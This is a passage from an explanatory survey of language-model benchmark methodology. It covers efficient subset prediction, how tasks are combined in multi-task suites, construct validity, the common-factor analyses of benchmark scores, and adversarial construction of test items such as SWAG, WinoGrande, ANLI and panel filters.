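Most of Fluid Benchmarking's gain in validity comes from scoring by ability, which alone cuts the rank error of randomly chosen items from 16.9 to 10.6. Adaptive selection accounts for most of the fall in variance. The fixed tinyBenchmarks subset predicts ranks fairly well but gives a noisier training curve than random items. Fluid Benchmarking's advantage in validity shrinks as the test grows. With 500 items, its rank error is 8.3, against 9.1 for random items scored by ordinary accuracy.

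The method tends to avoid mislabelled items, because these often have low discrimination. A 100-item MMLU session contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. An evaluator can also stop as soon as the ability estimate is precise enough, which took about 20 items early in one training run and over 80 midway through.

Adaptive tests make models harder to compare, though. Researchers can't use a paired test on two models that answered different items, so the comparison depends on the fitted curves being right. The curves also can't rank the difficulty of items that no earlier model solved, and an adaptive test soon gives those items to a stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly.

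Sometimes there are no suitable items to choose. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found few items with a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. The exact values are uncertain because the study included only 12 models, but if the gap is close to that large, even the best available items give little information about the strongest models.

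### What happens when the new model is the best yet

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the broadest test of these methods in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a few items, on 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. Every method used the complete results of a group of source models but only 50 answers from each target model. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the predicted and true full scores.

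The first experiment used a random three quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets. The second used the worst-scoring half as sources and the best 30% as targets, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a new leading model. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for five of the methods.

| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets better than all sources |
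|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A very simple method is to draw 50 items at random and use regression, fitted on the source models, to predict a model's full score from its results on those items. For models similar to the source models, this method did better than most methods that choose items carefully. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets improved it only slightly. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning how the sample relates to the full score, and little from the choice of items.

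For stronger models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points, three times the error of a plain average. With 200 items, its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0. Because the regression's error barely shrank as the sample grew, it came from bias rather than chance in which items were drawn. The tinyBenchmarks estimate was much less affected, but it was no longer more accurate than random sampling.

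Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It starts with the new model's score on a random sample of items, then uses the source models' results to predict which items the new model will get right. Suppose the model scores 60% on its 50 items, and the predictions average 60% on those items and 64% on the rest. The sample was probably a little hard, so the estimate rises to about 64%. If the source models' results don't help predict the new model's, the correction averages out to about zero, leaving roughly the plain average of the random sample. With stronger target models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though by only about 13% on average.

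Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the error is 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 points with the best method on 50. But the averages contradict it for similar models, where the error is 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 points with regression on 50 random items.

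### A second test of the same failure

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, show that careful selection can help when the models are similar. Their method picks items whose results track the full score without duplicating each other, then predicts the score with a regression that also uses pairs of items. They used 30 source models and kept 10% of the items in each of seven benchmarks.

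An appendix repeats the test with sources from the worst-scoring half and targets from the best 30%. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in points) and the share of model pairs in the wrong order, which is calculated from the appendix's rank correlations.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs misordered, similar | Pairs misordered, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
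| Selected items plus regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The best method for similar models is one of the worst for stronger ones, where it gets both the scores and the ranking wrong. The narrower range of target models can't explain the poor ranking, because random sampling ranks them about as well as before. AIPW has the lowest error for stronger models, but its confidence interval overlaps that of random sampling, so these results don't show that the extra work improves the estimates. Drawing the source models from the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half reduced the error of selection plus regression only to 8.6 points.

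A model's greater ability seems to affect prediction error more than its unfamiliarity does. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a family of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and then predicted its scores, their method's error was 1.92 points, barely above the 1.90 for familiar families.

### Why the prediction fails

The subset and the formula both depend on the mistakes that weaker models make. For example, a benchmark might have 400 easy items, 400 medium ones and 200 hard ones. If every past model solves all the easy items and none of the hard ones, their scores will fall between 40% and 80%, depending only on the medium items. A method that selects items to separate these models will choose only medium ones. The regression will then predict the full score as 40% plus 0.4 times the percentage correct on the chosen items.

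A new model that solves every item in the benchmark would get all the chosen items right, but the formula would predict a score of 80% instead of 100%. It would also predict 80% for a new model that solves half of the hard items, so it would underestimate both models and miss the difference between them. A random sample of 50 items would have contained about ten hard ones and shown that difference.

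Clustering partly protects against this because it keeps items from every part of the benchmark. But it can't distinguish between items that every past model failed. One anchor might represent all 200 hard items, so a single answer would move the weighted anchor score by 20 points.

Other recent work supports this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines a method that predicts performance from pairwise judgments and is calibrated on reference models. Removing the strongest reference models harmed the predictions much more than removing the weakest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models to choose whole benchmarks, then predicted the results of later models. Part of the apparent success came from the general rise in scores. In one setting with a January 2025 cutoff, no method had predictive value after correction for that rise.

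### Smaller tests for agents

Agents raise a further problem, because their results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Predictions of exact scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but predictions of rankings stayed stable.

Ndzomga's remedy is to test new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and ranked agents more reliably than random samples did. The rule roughly approximates selection by Fisher information, because among equally discriminating tasks, any with a success rate in that range provides at least 84% of the maximum information. It needs no fitted curves, and it keeps a much larger share of the benchmark than a 100-item subset of MMLU does. The finding is consistent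 with the failures above, since a new scaffold or a later release date need not mean a large jump in ability. If agents improve enough to solve nearly all the selected tasks, those tasks will no longer separate them, and someone will have to select new ones using updated success rates.

Some benchmarks can also shrink much further than others. *cua-speedrun* looked for the smallest subset that consistently preserved the ranking of the agents. For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, but its successor OSWorld2 needed 52 of 63.

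Some benchmark users don't need a full ranking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) considers a buyer who pays for each test run and wants an accurate agent within a budget. That buyer needs to know whether the chosen agent actually fits the budget and whether a better affordable one exists, but can ignore the order of the rest.

### When a small subset is enough

A chosen subset is fairly safe to use when the models being tested fall within the ability range of the models used to build it. This is true of much routine work, such as tracking a training run, comparing prompts or testing variants of a model that is well behind the best ones. A two-point error matters little if the aim is to detect a ten-point change.

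A few chosen items can't safely replace the full benchmark when a model may be the best so far, or when the lead is only one or two points. A model that solves nearly every chosen item is a warning sign. For new leading models, a random sample is better, as large as the budget allows and with the same items for each model so that a paired test is possible. AIPW may improve the estimate slightly. Any subset also has the limits of the benchmark it replaces. Even a perfect prediction of scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified wouldn't separate the leading models, because the full benchmark can't separate them either.

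### Choosing benchmarks for small experiments

Before training a large model, developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, compare the models on a benchmark and use the dataset that produced the best one. This works only if the ranking of the small models holds at the larger scale.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a way to find benchmarks with that property. Signal is the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. When the ratio of signal to noise is high, the differences between models are large compared with the fluctuations in each model's score.

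They tested the idea on models trained on 25 datasets, using models of 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at one billion. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of model pairs that kept the same order. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

Removing items can raise a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. When Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by this ratio, the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and predicted the order of the larger models correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. Low ratios may partly reflect wrong answer keys, but the evidence is thin. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance.

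Changing the metric helped more. Small models solve so few mathematics problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues measured how probable each model considered the correct answer, which shows progress even when the model's own answer is wrong. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy at 150 million parameters predicted the order at one billion for 51% of pairs, which is about chance, while the probability measure predicted it for 90%.

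The models whose rankings were predicted in these results had at most one billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models have. A benchmark that separates small models well may be so easy for large ones that it doesn't separate them, so developers need to recalculate the ratio as their models grow.

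## How does a benchmark's scope change its ranking?

A narrow benchmark such as SWE-bench tests one kind of work, so it is fairly clear what its ranking measures. A broad suite such as HELM covers many kinds, can reveal weaknesses that a narrow test would miss, and may stay useful after models master some of its tasks. But a suite has to combine results that have no common unit, such as five points on a law exam and five points on a coding test.

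In this invented example, three models take three tests:

| Model | Arithmetic | Law | Coding | Average score | Average rank | Average score, coding counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 62 | 74.0 | 2.00 | 71.0 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 64 | 68.7 | 1.67 | 67.5 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 84 | 70.0 | 2.33 | 73.5 |

Three narrow benchmarks would produce three different winners. In a suite that combines them, the winner depends on how the scores are combined. Model A has the best average score because it leads by 20 points in arithmetic. Model B has the worst average score but the best average rank, since it comes first or second on every test. Model C wins if coding counts twice, which would be sensible for a suite aimed at programmers.

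Averaging scores gives the most influence to the tests on which the models differ most. Scores span 30 points in arithmetic and only 6 in law, so law hardly affects the average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) points out that a plain average implicitly favours tasks with more headroom. Averaging ranks gives every test equal influence but ignores the size of the gaps. B's two-point lead over A in law then counts as much as A's 20-point lead over B in arithmetic, even though two points could be luck. One compromise is to sort accuracies into one-point bins before ranking, so that models in the same bin share a rank.

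### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call a suite cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections around 1950 applies to ordinal suites. With at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal suite can meet all four of these conditions:

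- Every possible combination of task rankings produces an overall ranking (universality).
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the suite (Pareto efficiency).
- No single task always decides the outcome (non-dictatorship).
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models take part (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Average ranks meet the first three conditions, so they must fail the last. Suppose two more models join the invented suite, scoring 80 and 78 in arithmetic and below 60 in law and coding. B drops from second to fourth in arithmetic, and its average rank worsens from 1.67 to 2.33. A's average rank is still 2.00, so A now beats B, although neither model has changed and their order relative to each other is the same on every task. HELM's mean win rate has the same weakness, because it puts models in the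 same order as their average ranks when every model takes every task and there are no ties.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover cardinal suites, where each model's average stays the same when other models join. But the rankings in these suites depend on the scale of each task's scores. If a builder replaced half of a task's answer keys with random ones, the expected gaps between models on that task would halve, and so would its influence on the average. The task would still rank the models the same way, so Zhang and Hardt treat such a change as irrelevant to the comparison.

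They then measure two properties of real suites. The first is diversity, or how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Diversity is 0 when the rankings are identical and near 1 when they are unrelated. In the invented suite the totals are 6, 5 and 7, so S is 2 and the diversity is 0.89.

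The other property is sensitivity, the largest change in the final ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. For cardinal suites, Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of random answer keys that reordered the models most. For ordinal suites, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for the lower-ranked models whose entry would reorder that group most. The table shows three of the seven cardinal suites:

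| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models reordered | Largest move by one model, as a share of the longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Rankings were less stable in more diverse suites. Diversity correlated with the share of model pairs that changed order, at 0.96 for cardinal suites and 0.61 for the eleven ordinal suites. In more than half of the ordinal suites, at least one model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

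These are worst cases, and some of the changes are hard to call irrelevant. The random answer keys could cut a task's influence to a hundredth or less, which is almost the same as removing the task. Under a milder limit that kept at least a tenth of each task's keys, the largest moves still ranged from 18% to 71%. Seven of the ordinal suites test image generators and have only 26 models each, so the top fifth is about five models, and a move of two places counts as moving half the ranking. The trend lines also include two artificial suites, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which lie at opposite extremes by design.

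### Why diverse suites are less stable

The trade-off arises because one model's lead over another in a weighted average is the weighted sum of its leads on the separate tasks. If A beat C on every task, no weights could put C ahead. But A leads C by 30 points in arithmetic and 4 in law, and trails by 22 in coding. If arithmetic and law share the remaining weight equally, C overtakes A once coding counts for more than 44% of the total. A suite of similar tasks has few pairs of models where each leads on some tasks, so its ranking is stable, but it shows little more than one of its tasks would alone.

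This kind of instability comes from real differences in what the models are good at, so more items per task won't remove it. But some of the measured diversity is probably due to chance. The Open LLM Leaderboard figures cover the top 100 of several thousand models, and closely matched models will swap places from task to task by luck. More items per task would reduce this chance variation.

A benchmark builder who wants a single ranking has to justify the weight given to each task, for example by matching the weights to the work a group of users does. Without such a justification, the separate task scores are more informative than the total.

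### Choosing which tasks to report

Leaving out a task is the same as giving it zero weight. Using results for about 55 models, Dehghani and colleagues rescored SuperGLUE with different selections of its eight tasks. The 70 ways of choosing four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three. Some of this variation is probably noise, because most of the models were variants of the same architecture and any change of order counted as a disagreement, however small the gap. They found a similar pattern on Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs. The model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks they list.

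A method can look superior because a field happens to settle on tasks that suit it, which Dehghani and colleagues call the benchmark lottery. Seven of GLUE's tasks, for example, require a model to compare two pieces of text, which favours architectures that process both together. Once reviewers expect GLUE results from every new model, methods with other strengths are at a disadvantage. In fields without standard tasks, researchers can pick tasks that suit their method, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery".

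Language model developers can now choose from dozens of benchmarks. Google launched Gemini 3 in late 2025 with a table showing the model ahead on 19 of them, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Published results have many gaps. BenchPress, a 2026 compilation of scores from papers and developers' documentation, covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but *Submodular Benchmark Selection* reports that it contains only 33.8% of the possible scores.

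Gaps in reported scores can let developers select favorable results, though many gaps have innocent causes, such as the cost of testing or a benchmark being newer than the model. If two models are equally good and luck decides which one leads on each of 40 benchmarks, each will lead on about 20, and either developer could publish a table showing only its wins.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that selective reporting of commercial models' results also distorted comparisons within a single leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. Publishing every result would stop developers from choosing which ones to report, but someone would still have to decide which tasks to include.

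### Can a dataset stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no choice of tasks would justify calling a benchmark general. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. They argue that adding tasks wouldn't make a benchmark general, just as adding more of the museum's arbitrary rooms, such as the one for carrots, wouldn't make its claim true.

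They complain that builders choose tasks for convenience, when a test of general language understanding should take its tasks from a theory of what that understanding involves. The builders of GLUE and SuperGLUE used what was available, so the suites neglect pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence means.

Datasets also reflect where their material comes from. In ImageNet, a computer vision benchmark of labelled photographs, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Understanding language also requires knowledge of the world, which is too open-ended for any dataset to cover.

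Raji and colleagues also object to how people use the scores. In 2021, for example, Microsoft called a SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

A random sample of a few thousand items can represent a much larger population, as the formulas for standard errors assume, so the museum argument is too broad if it rests only on datasets being finite. The difficulty is that nobody has defined the population of tasks that a "general" benchmark is supposed to sample.

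According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a benchmark score supports a conclusion about further items of the same kind if the test items are independent of the model, drawn at random from a single distribution and numerous enough. On this view, anyone who draws a conclusion about other tasks, or about an ability such as language understanding, has to state the extra assumptions it needs and defend them with separate evidence.

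Many builders don't do this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks:

- About 22% of the papers gave no definition of what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Where papers did give definitions, 47.8% of these were contested.
- In 12.3%, the builders took all their items from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they did so partly. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.
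- Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.
- Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

A benchmark score can predict less when the problems are designed for convenience. Candidates take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on the exam doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

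The review is better evidence about academic practice than about the benchmarks that developers quote most. It counts every paper equally, whether or not anyone uses the benchmark, and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Its categories also involve judgment. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the builders' favour, 55.2% of the papers defined a space of tasks and deliberately selected items from it for at least part of the benchmark.

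### Why do most benchmarks agree?

Benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarize this agreement. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If K benchmarks all had the same correlation r with each other, the first component would capture this share of the variation:

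(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For 17 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a share of 90% for 19 models on five standard benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and attributed 75% of the variation to one factor for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

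The first component tends to capture less of the variation in scores when the tests are more varied, although the studies also differ in their models and methods. It captured about half of the variation in Epoch AI's larger collection and 39% in *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* needed eight components to explain 90% of the variation across 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

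These results support the claim that existing models differ mainly along one dimension, so a model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on most others. Epoch AI uses this common factor to combine 59 benchmarks into a single index. The results also make the critique by Raji and colleagues matter less in practice, because even an arbitrary suite may separate strong models from weak ones.

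But the correlations don't show what the common dimension is. Children with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies because both increase with age, but that doesn't make foot size a measure of vocabulary. For language models, the common cause may be model size. Kearns found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores appears to be largely a proxy for model size, and in *CogBattery* the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping data, and that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors and optimize for the same known benchmarks.

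Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. A smaller second component, which was only borderline significant, gives slight support to the contingent view. Anthropic's Claude models of the time scored high on it because they were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

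The correlations also don't show that each benchmark measures what its name suggests. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, and the gap should be much larger if each benchmark measured the ability it is named for. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed results for over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They settled on a statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, so each benchmark does seem to measure something of its own, which could be the intended ability or familiarity with the question format. They also found correlations between items that none of their statistical models explained.

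Some benchmarks clearly test something other than what their names suggest. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a 2026 post by the blogger shash42, argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score. At least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, can be answered without the image. PostTrainBench is meant to track the automation of AI research, and gives an agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small model. In most runs, the two best agents trained the small model on published reasoning from a stronger one. Benchmarks with such shortcuts may still correlate well with others.

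Benchmarks can also correlate highly and still rank models differently, because correlations depend on how much the models differ. Epoch AI warns that almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover both. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 because each reflects a common ability plus independent variation. Among models with only a third of the spread in ability, they would correlate at about 0.23. The common ability therefore reveals little about the order of the leading models, where the choice of tasks matters most.

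Krakauer's results by period are consistent with this, but the samples are tiny. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

### Training every model for the test

Benchmarks may disagree partly because developers prepare their models for different tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same preparation. They fine-tuned each of 61 open models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark.

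| Measure | Models as supplied | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation captured by the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation captured by the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a rise in τ from 0.52 to 0.76 means that the benchmarks order 88% of model pairs the same way, up from 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

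A further test suggests that fine-tuning did not create this agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text before any fine-tuning. For base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

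Zhang and colleagues' method measures what a model can do after further training, which they call its potential, while an ordinary benchmark measures what the model can do as supplied. Their experiment can't distinguish a model that does well in mathematics because its developer drilled it on a particular question format from one whose developer taught it more mathematics. Equal training removes an unfair advantage in the first case but may hide a real one in the second.

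Greater agreement between rankings doesn't prove that they are more valid. After fine-tuning, the first component still rises with the amount of computation used in the original training, so the rankings may agree because they all reflect scale. Training on a benchmark's own data could also teach every model the same artifacts. The choice of benchmarks may also have raised agreement, since Zhang and colleagues excluded six for problems such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve after fine-tuning.

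Potential is probably the better guide for choosing an open model to adapt, but someone buying access to a finished model needs to know how it performs as supplied. The method would also be hard to apply to many leading models, because some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult and many newer benchmarks have no training data.

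## How are models used to make test items harder?

Benchmark items may be too easy to distinguish between strong models. Builders can make a test harder by running a model on candidate items and keeping the ones it gets wrong, or by asking people to write items until the model makes a mistake. The model used in either method is called the adversary model.

### Replacing detectable wrong options

People who write wrong answers for a multiple-choice test tend to leave cues in them. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to avoid this by generating the wrong answers with a language model and filtering out those that a classifier could detect. Each SWAG question describes a scene from a video caption and asks what happens next. If a woman has just sat down at a piano on stage, the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one of the wrong endings, she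 sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes 1,023 endings for each scene, and the program starts with a few of them as the wrong options.
2. A classifier learns to tell real endings from generated ones, using a random 80% of the scenes.
3. The classifier scores the endings of the other 20%. For each scene, the program takes two wrong endings that scored below the real one and replaces them with unused endings that score higher.
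4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until the classifier does little better than chance.
5. People check the results. A question stays only if a worker ranks the real ending first or second among six, and endings that the worker calls gibberish drop out.

Zellers and colleagues limited the classifier to stylistic features, such as length and word choice, because style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models scored below 60%.

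BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still scored 74.8% when they gave it only the four endings without the scene, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. The generated endings evidently still had a recognisable style that SWAG's simpler classifiers had missed.

Filtering with BERT made the items hard only when a better generator wrote the wrong endings. With endings from SWAG's generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because even the best of the 1,023 candidates were too unlike human writing. With endings from GPT, a better generator, it fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them, and added longer passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the resulting benchmark, while people scored 95.6%.

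After filtering, people scored only 60% on the questions from video captions, partly because some of the supposedly wrong endings were realistic. Zellers and colleagues had workers flag such endings and replaced them over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%.

### Dropping predictable items with AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes whole items from an existing pool. It targets those whose answers a very simple classifier can predict from a stronger model's internal representation of the text. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it for *WinoGrande*, a test in which the solver decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

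1. The builders train RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 6,000 of the 53,000 items and then discard those 6,000.
2. RoBERTa turns each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. The program trains 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 embeddings. A linear classifier only adds up the numbers with fixed weights. Each one then predicts the answers to the items it wasn't trained on.
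4. An item's predictability score is the share of those predictions that are correct. If 50 classifiers predict an item and 45 are right, its score is 0.9.
5. The program removes the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75, and returns to step 3. It stops when fewer than 500 items reach that threshold.

The final benchmark had 12,282 items, a little over a quarter of the pool. One removed item was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Both "loved" and "exciting" are positive, so a classifier could match the two words without understanding the sentence. In one item that stayed, Robert woke at nine and Samuel woke at six, and the solver had to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

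AFLite removes items whose answers a linear classifier can predict from RoBERTa embeddings, but it does not test whether that predictability comes from an artifact. If an embedding already reflects genuine understanding of the item, the classifier may predict the answer for that reason, and AFLite will remove a good item.

Benchmark builders usually apply adversarial filtering to the pool of items before dividing it into training and test sets. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted the method to filter only the test set. They trained classifiers on the training items alone, then used them to score the test items.

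### Writing items until a model fails

In adversarial collection, people write new items while a model answers them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither.

1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three labels.
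2. The writer composes a statement that deserves the label but that the model might classify wrongly.
3. The model responds with a probability for each label. If it gets the label right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
4. Two other people check each statement that fooled the model, and a third settles any disagreement.
5. The test set takes only confirmed failures. The builders train a stronger model on the round's other data and start a new round with it.

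For example, one passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer asked to contradict the passage wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly answered that this followed from the passage.

BERT was the adversary in the first of three rounds, so it scored 0% on that round's test set. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. These adversaries scored about 20% on the test sets from their own rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing.

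Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the method to reading comprehension. Their dataset, AdversarialQA, has three parts, each with a different adversary: BiDAF (an older reading model), BERT and RoBERTa. The writer asks a question about a Wikipedia passage and highlights the answer, and the model highlights its own. Because answers can differ slightly in length, the program compares them by word overlap:

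F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the writer's answer + words in the model's answer)

A person writing a question for the test has to try again if the model's answer overlaps too much with the correct one. Overlap is measured by F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, and the limit is 40%. "New York" and "New York City" share two words and have five in total, so their F1 is 4/5, or 80%, and the writer has to try again. A question stays in the test set only if at least one of three other people can answer it.

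Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people. Average human F1 on the test sets was 78.5% for questions written against BiDAF, 76.9% for those against BERT and 73.7% for those against RoBERTa.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public platform for adversarial collection, with tasks in language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Anyone with a browser could try to fool the current model, and other people checked the successful attempts. In the sentiment task, Kiela and colleagues found that writers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real product or service review than when they wrote from scratch. Benchmark builders can repeat the process indefinitely, although many rounds create new problems.

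### Panel filters

A panel filter runs several models on every candidate item and keeps the item only if few enough of them solve it. Builders of newer benchmarks often use this method because it works on finished questions and needs no training.

To build *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small open models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added harder questions from other sources and had experts review the answers. BigCodeBench-Hard is the difficult part of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. According to Li, it keeps 148 of the 1,140 tasks, and one criterion for keeping a task is that fewer than half of a panel of models solved it.

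Two benchmarks for models that read images and text remove questions that too many models answer correctly. *LIME* (2024) drops those that at least six of ten open models get right. It also sends questions that no model solved to GPT-4V and then to human reviewers, since the question may be faulty. *ProactiveBench* (2026) tests whether models ask for more information when they need it. Its builders remove items that too many models can answer in the first turn, before any such request.

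| Benchmark | Panel | An item can stay if |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8 small open models | at most 4 answer correctly |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | a panel of models | fewer than half solve it |
| Humanity's Last Exam, short-answer questions | leading models | none answers correctly |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions | leading models | at most one answers correctly |
| LIME | 10 open models | at most 5 answer correctly |
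| ProactiveBench | 22 models | at most 5 answer correctly in the first turn |

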